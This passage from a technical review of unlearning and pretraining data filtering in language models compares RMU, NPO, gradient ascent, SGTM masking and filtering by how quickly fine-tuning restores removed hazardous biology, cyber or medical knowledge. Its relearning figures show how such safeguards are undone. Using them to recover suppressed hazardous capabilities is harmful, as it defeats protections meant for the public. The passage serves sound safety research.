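where p is now the probability of the whole text, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, β is a setting and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and 0.2 once the text has become nine times less likely.

The other family works on the model's internal activity. The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It picks a random direction u and trains the model so that its activity h on unwanted text moves towards a multiple of u, while its activity on other text stays close to the original h₀:

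L = ‖h(unwanted) − cu‖² + ‖h(other) − h₀(other)‖²

Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up. Neither family of methods measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights, so any change that spoils the output or scrambles the activations satisfies the training objective.

### Fifty steps against 350

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge remains after RMU. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of them from biology articles. They removed biology in four ways, then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

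| How they removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to regain it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting reserved weights (SGTM) | 350 | 92 million |

The savings after RMU are 1 − 50/350, or about 0.86, compared with the strictly filtered model, and 0.85 compared with the weakly filtered one. The strictly filtered model needed about two thirds as much biology text as all of Wikipedia had supplied, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth. RMU had mostly suppressed the biology. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also proposes relearning speed as a measure of unlearning.

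### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

The last row of the table shows Shilov and colleagues' own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. When the model trained on articles labelled as biology, the whole network computed the prediction but only the reserved weights changed. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero during the computation, so the rest of the network learned to predict text without them. On all remaining text, every weight trained normally. After training, they deleted the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

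Labels are never perfect, and articles on other subjects always contain some biology. When a filter misses some of this material, the model learns from it. With SGTM, much of what the model learns from unlabelled material is still stored in the reserved weights, because they already handle the subject and receive the strongest gradients from it. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

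SGTM reduces some general ability. On subjects unrelated to biology, the Wikipedia model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less computing power (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models got slightly better at the remaining subjects, because they spent the same amount of training on those subjects alone. But the strict filter made its model worse at medicine and chemistry, and SGTM preserved more of both while removing more biology.

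Deleting the weights made the model about as resistant to relearning biology as strict filtering did. Part of this resistance may come from the model being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, so that both were equally good at other subjects. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the two models relearned biology at the same pace.

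Roland and colleagues built a similar system with a separate small module for each subject. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off gave much the same result as filtering that subject out of the training data, even after they briefly fine-tuned the model on the subject. The results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run replaced five and used a fifth of the compute.

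Moving knowledge after a model has learned it is harder than keeping most of it out of the weights that will be retained, as SGTM does. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous biology knowledge within trained mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks called experts. It trained the models to use new experts for the subject and then removed those experts. After removal alone, the remaining weights still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on a hazardous biology test, so the method needed a clean-up stage.

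### Filtering a larger model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested plain filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from hazardous biology papers and checked every document against it. Their stronger filter dropped any document with at least two of the terms, removing 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless, so it dropped only 4.96% there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

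The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. They found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains the model so that its internal activity on harmful text becomes perpendicular to what it was before. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

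A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts into its prompt, because it can read about facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the last stage of pretraining, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology helped the models to guess. They had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test.

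How much knowledge RMU appears to leave behind depends on how thoroughly the subject was filtered from the comparison model's training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Filtering out whole documents made the largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering out individual medical words and phrases made it only as good as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. To reach the medical ability that an RMU-treated model regained with further training, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens and the word-filtered model 13 times as many. The RMU-treated model's savings in tokens are therefore 0.33 compared with the document-filtered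 model and 0.92 compared with the word-filtered one. RMU's disadvantage relative to filtering also grew with model size.

### Training against a subject from the start

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained models against it during pretraining. They ranked web text by medical content and removed the top fifth. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. As a baseline, they applied the unlearning method RMU to the filtered model, using as much medical text as the gradient ascent did.

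| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

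Suppression more than doubled the fine-tuning required at every model size. If we treat the filtered model as the one never taught medicine, the largest suppressed model's savings are 1 − 20.4, or about −19. Earlier training on a subject usually helps a network learn it faster, but here the suppressed network learned far more slowly, while its loss on other web text hardly changed.

Early training can therefore limit later learning on purpose as well as by accident. Glarou and Jaggi started the suppression at the beginning of training, a fifth of the way through, or three fifths of the way through, with the same number of suppression steps each time. The latest start gave the most resistance, at 6.8 times filtering against 4.1 for the model with 224 million parameters, and 16.0 against 13.5 for the one with 521 million. This differs from the critical period for blurred images, in which a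 fault does the most harm early on. In the larger model, however, an early start did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The researchers suggest that a network has to develop separate features for medicine before training can suppress them selectively, and that larger networks reach this stage sooner.

The comparison with RMU changes both the timing and the method, so it does not prove that suppression works better because it happens during pretraining. It is also unclear why the suppressed models are slow to learn medicine. They might have lost features that medicine needs, or their weights might have settled where medical text produces little useful gradient. Fine-tuning them on another unfamiliar subject would show whether they are slow to learn only medicine.

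A high loss before fine-tuning did not predict resistance to it. In one variant, the suppression steps and the ordinary steps shared the optimiser's running averages. In a model with 113 million parameters, sharing the averages raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when they were separate. Almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and both versions needed about 1.6 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone.

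The absolute numbers are small. Two million tokens are 0.01% of what the largest model read in pretraining, and the filtered model needed only 0.1 million, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. The two results use different measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on medical papers, which a model can reduce by learning their style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested question answering. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones long after their loss on papers had recovered. Token filtering caught up with suppression on those questions by the end of fine-tuning.

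### Why removal after training is shallow

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined what unlearning changes inside a model. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying the neuron's activity by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activity. A positive influence raises the answer's probability, and a negative one lowers it. If a neuron has an influence of +0.2 on a fact, unlearning can reduce that influence to zero, or it can give another neuron an influence of −0.2. Either change would keep the fact out of the output, but the second would leave it in the network.

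In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the common unlearning methods mostly suppressed knowledge rather than removing it. Negative influences grew by more than positive ones shrank. The result resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) also attributes the failure of unlearning to such suppression.

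Suppressors are easy to disturb. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU each reduced the Llama model's accuracy on a set of facts about celebrities from 92% to zero. After Yang and colleagues retrained the models on a tenth of these facts, accuracy on the rest was 68%, 18% and 53% respectively. Training on 1,000 ordinary instructions that contained none of the facts restored accuracy to between 14% and 19%. Some of these correct answers may be guesses, but we can't tell how many without a version of Llama retrained without the facts, and none exists.

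Benign relearning, in which a model recovers forgotten facts after training on unrelated text, is stronger evidence of suppression than fast relearning is. If the new text does not contain the forgotten facts, the model must have had them already. Yoon and colleagues found that text on the same topic as the forgotten facts restores them little better than other text when both get the same number of training steps. In their Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well. Researchers had thought that recovery depends on a shared topic, but the earlier comparison had given the more relevant texts more training steps.

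They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately, using a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. They checked whether further training would let the model give the ten authors' full names again. Training on other facts about those ten, such as their birthplaces, brought back fewer names than training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the other facts recovered no names, while a few steps of training on the full-name questions recovered some. Unlearning had apparently taught the model not to answer questions of that form, and practice at answering them reversed this. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, further training recovered less, and unlearning did less harm to the model's general ability.

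Two further papers explain the reversal by the directions in which the model's activity changes. On any subject, activity varies a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changes the few dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified model, the share that relearning recovers along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is

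1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. By the time relearning has recovered 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 1, it has recovered only 3% along one with a variance of 0.01.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, add that the dominant directions are mostly not specific to the unwanted subject. In hazardous biology text, they correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and very common words such as "the". Changing them damages the model's general ability, and further training on similar text tends to restore them. In the weight changes they analysed, the 50 most dominant directions accounted for 34% of the change from fine-tuning on hazardous text and 33% to 41% of the change from the usual unlearning methods.

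The two explanations are compatible. Adding suppressors along directions that the network uses for many texts quickly raises the loss on one subject, and almost any later training produces strong gradients along those same directions.

### What newer methods gain

Each diagnosis has led to a method. Yang and colleagues penalise the growth of negative influences, so that unlearning has to weaken the neurons that support a fact. When they retrained the Llama model on a tenth of the facts, its accuracy on the rest was 15%, only slightly better than the 18% with NPO (lower is better). In a Qwen model of the same size, accuracy was 5% with their method and 23% with NPO, but theirs rose to 29% when they retrained on three tenths of the facts.

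Xiao and colleagues leave the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. They tested this on questions about cyberattacks, which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model originally answered with 57.6% accuracy. The unlearning method RMU reduced accuracy to 28.7%, but relearning on other questions of the same kind raised it to 54.6%. With their change alone, accuracy after relearning was barely lower, at 53.9%. It was lowest, at 31.6%, when they combined their change with a different unlearning loss and an existing method that removes dominant directions from the gradient. The same combination without their change gave 37.2%. The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge in both cases.

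Sondej and colleagues filter the gradient in a similar way, so that only about 6% of the weight changes lie in the 50 most dominant directions. They tested three models on five kinds of unwanted content, comparing methods at equal levels of disturbance to ordinary text. After relearning, the drop in the probability of the unwanted answers from its original level was 4 to 40 times as large with their method as with the best of five older ones. These factors only compare unlearning methods with one another, so they don't show how close any of them comes to retraining.

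*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) did include a retrained model. The experiments again used invented authors, in a model with 1 billion parameters, and the relearning data mixed forgotten and retained facts. The paper's own method zeroes the weights that matter more for the forgotten facts than for the retained ones. Training on other material can hardly restore a weight that only the forgotten facts activate, just as training on chemistry text does not change the specialised music features in Feng and colleagues' theory. The forgetting score in the table measures how much of the forgotten answers a model reproduces, so lower is better.

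| Model | Forgetting score before relearning | Forgetting score after | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.598 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| Zeroed weights, milder setting | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.526 |
| Zeroed weights, stronger setting | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.463 |

RMU looked fairly close to the retrained model before relearning but was the furthest from it afterwards. The stronger setting of the new method came closest, but it removed more than a fifth of the model's general ability. The distance between the weights before and after unlearning was a poor predictor of how well a method would withstand relearning, and which weights had changed mattered more.

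Lee and colleagues avoid having to find the right weights by replacing most of them. They first unlearn a subject with a standard method, then train a second network to copy the first one's outputs, a process called distillation. This passes on the useful abilities but not the knowledge that the first network merely suppresses. They start the second network as a damaged copy of the first to save computing power. The damage comes from the same shrink-and-perturb step that Ash and Adams used to improve warm starts, but here the aim is reversed, to remove part of what the old weights hold. At its strongest setting, the method matched a retrained model's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Damaging the copy less reduces the computing power needed to repair it, but the unwanted knowledge then comes back sooner.
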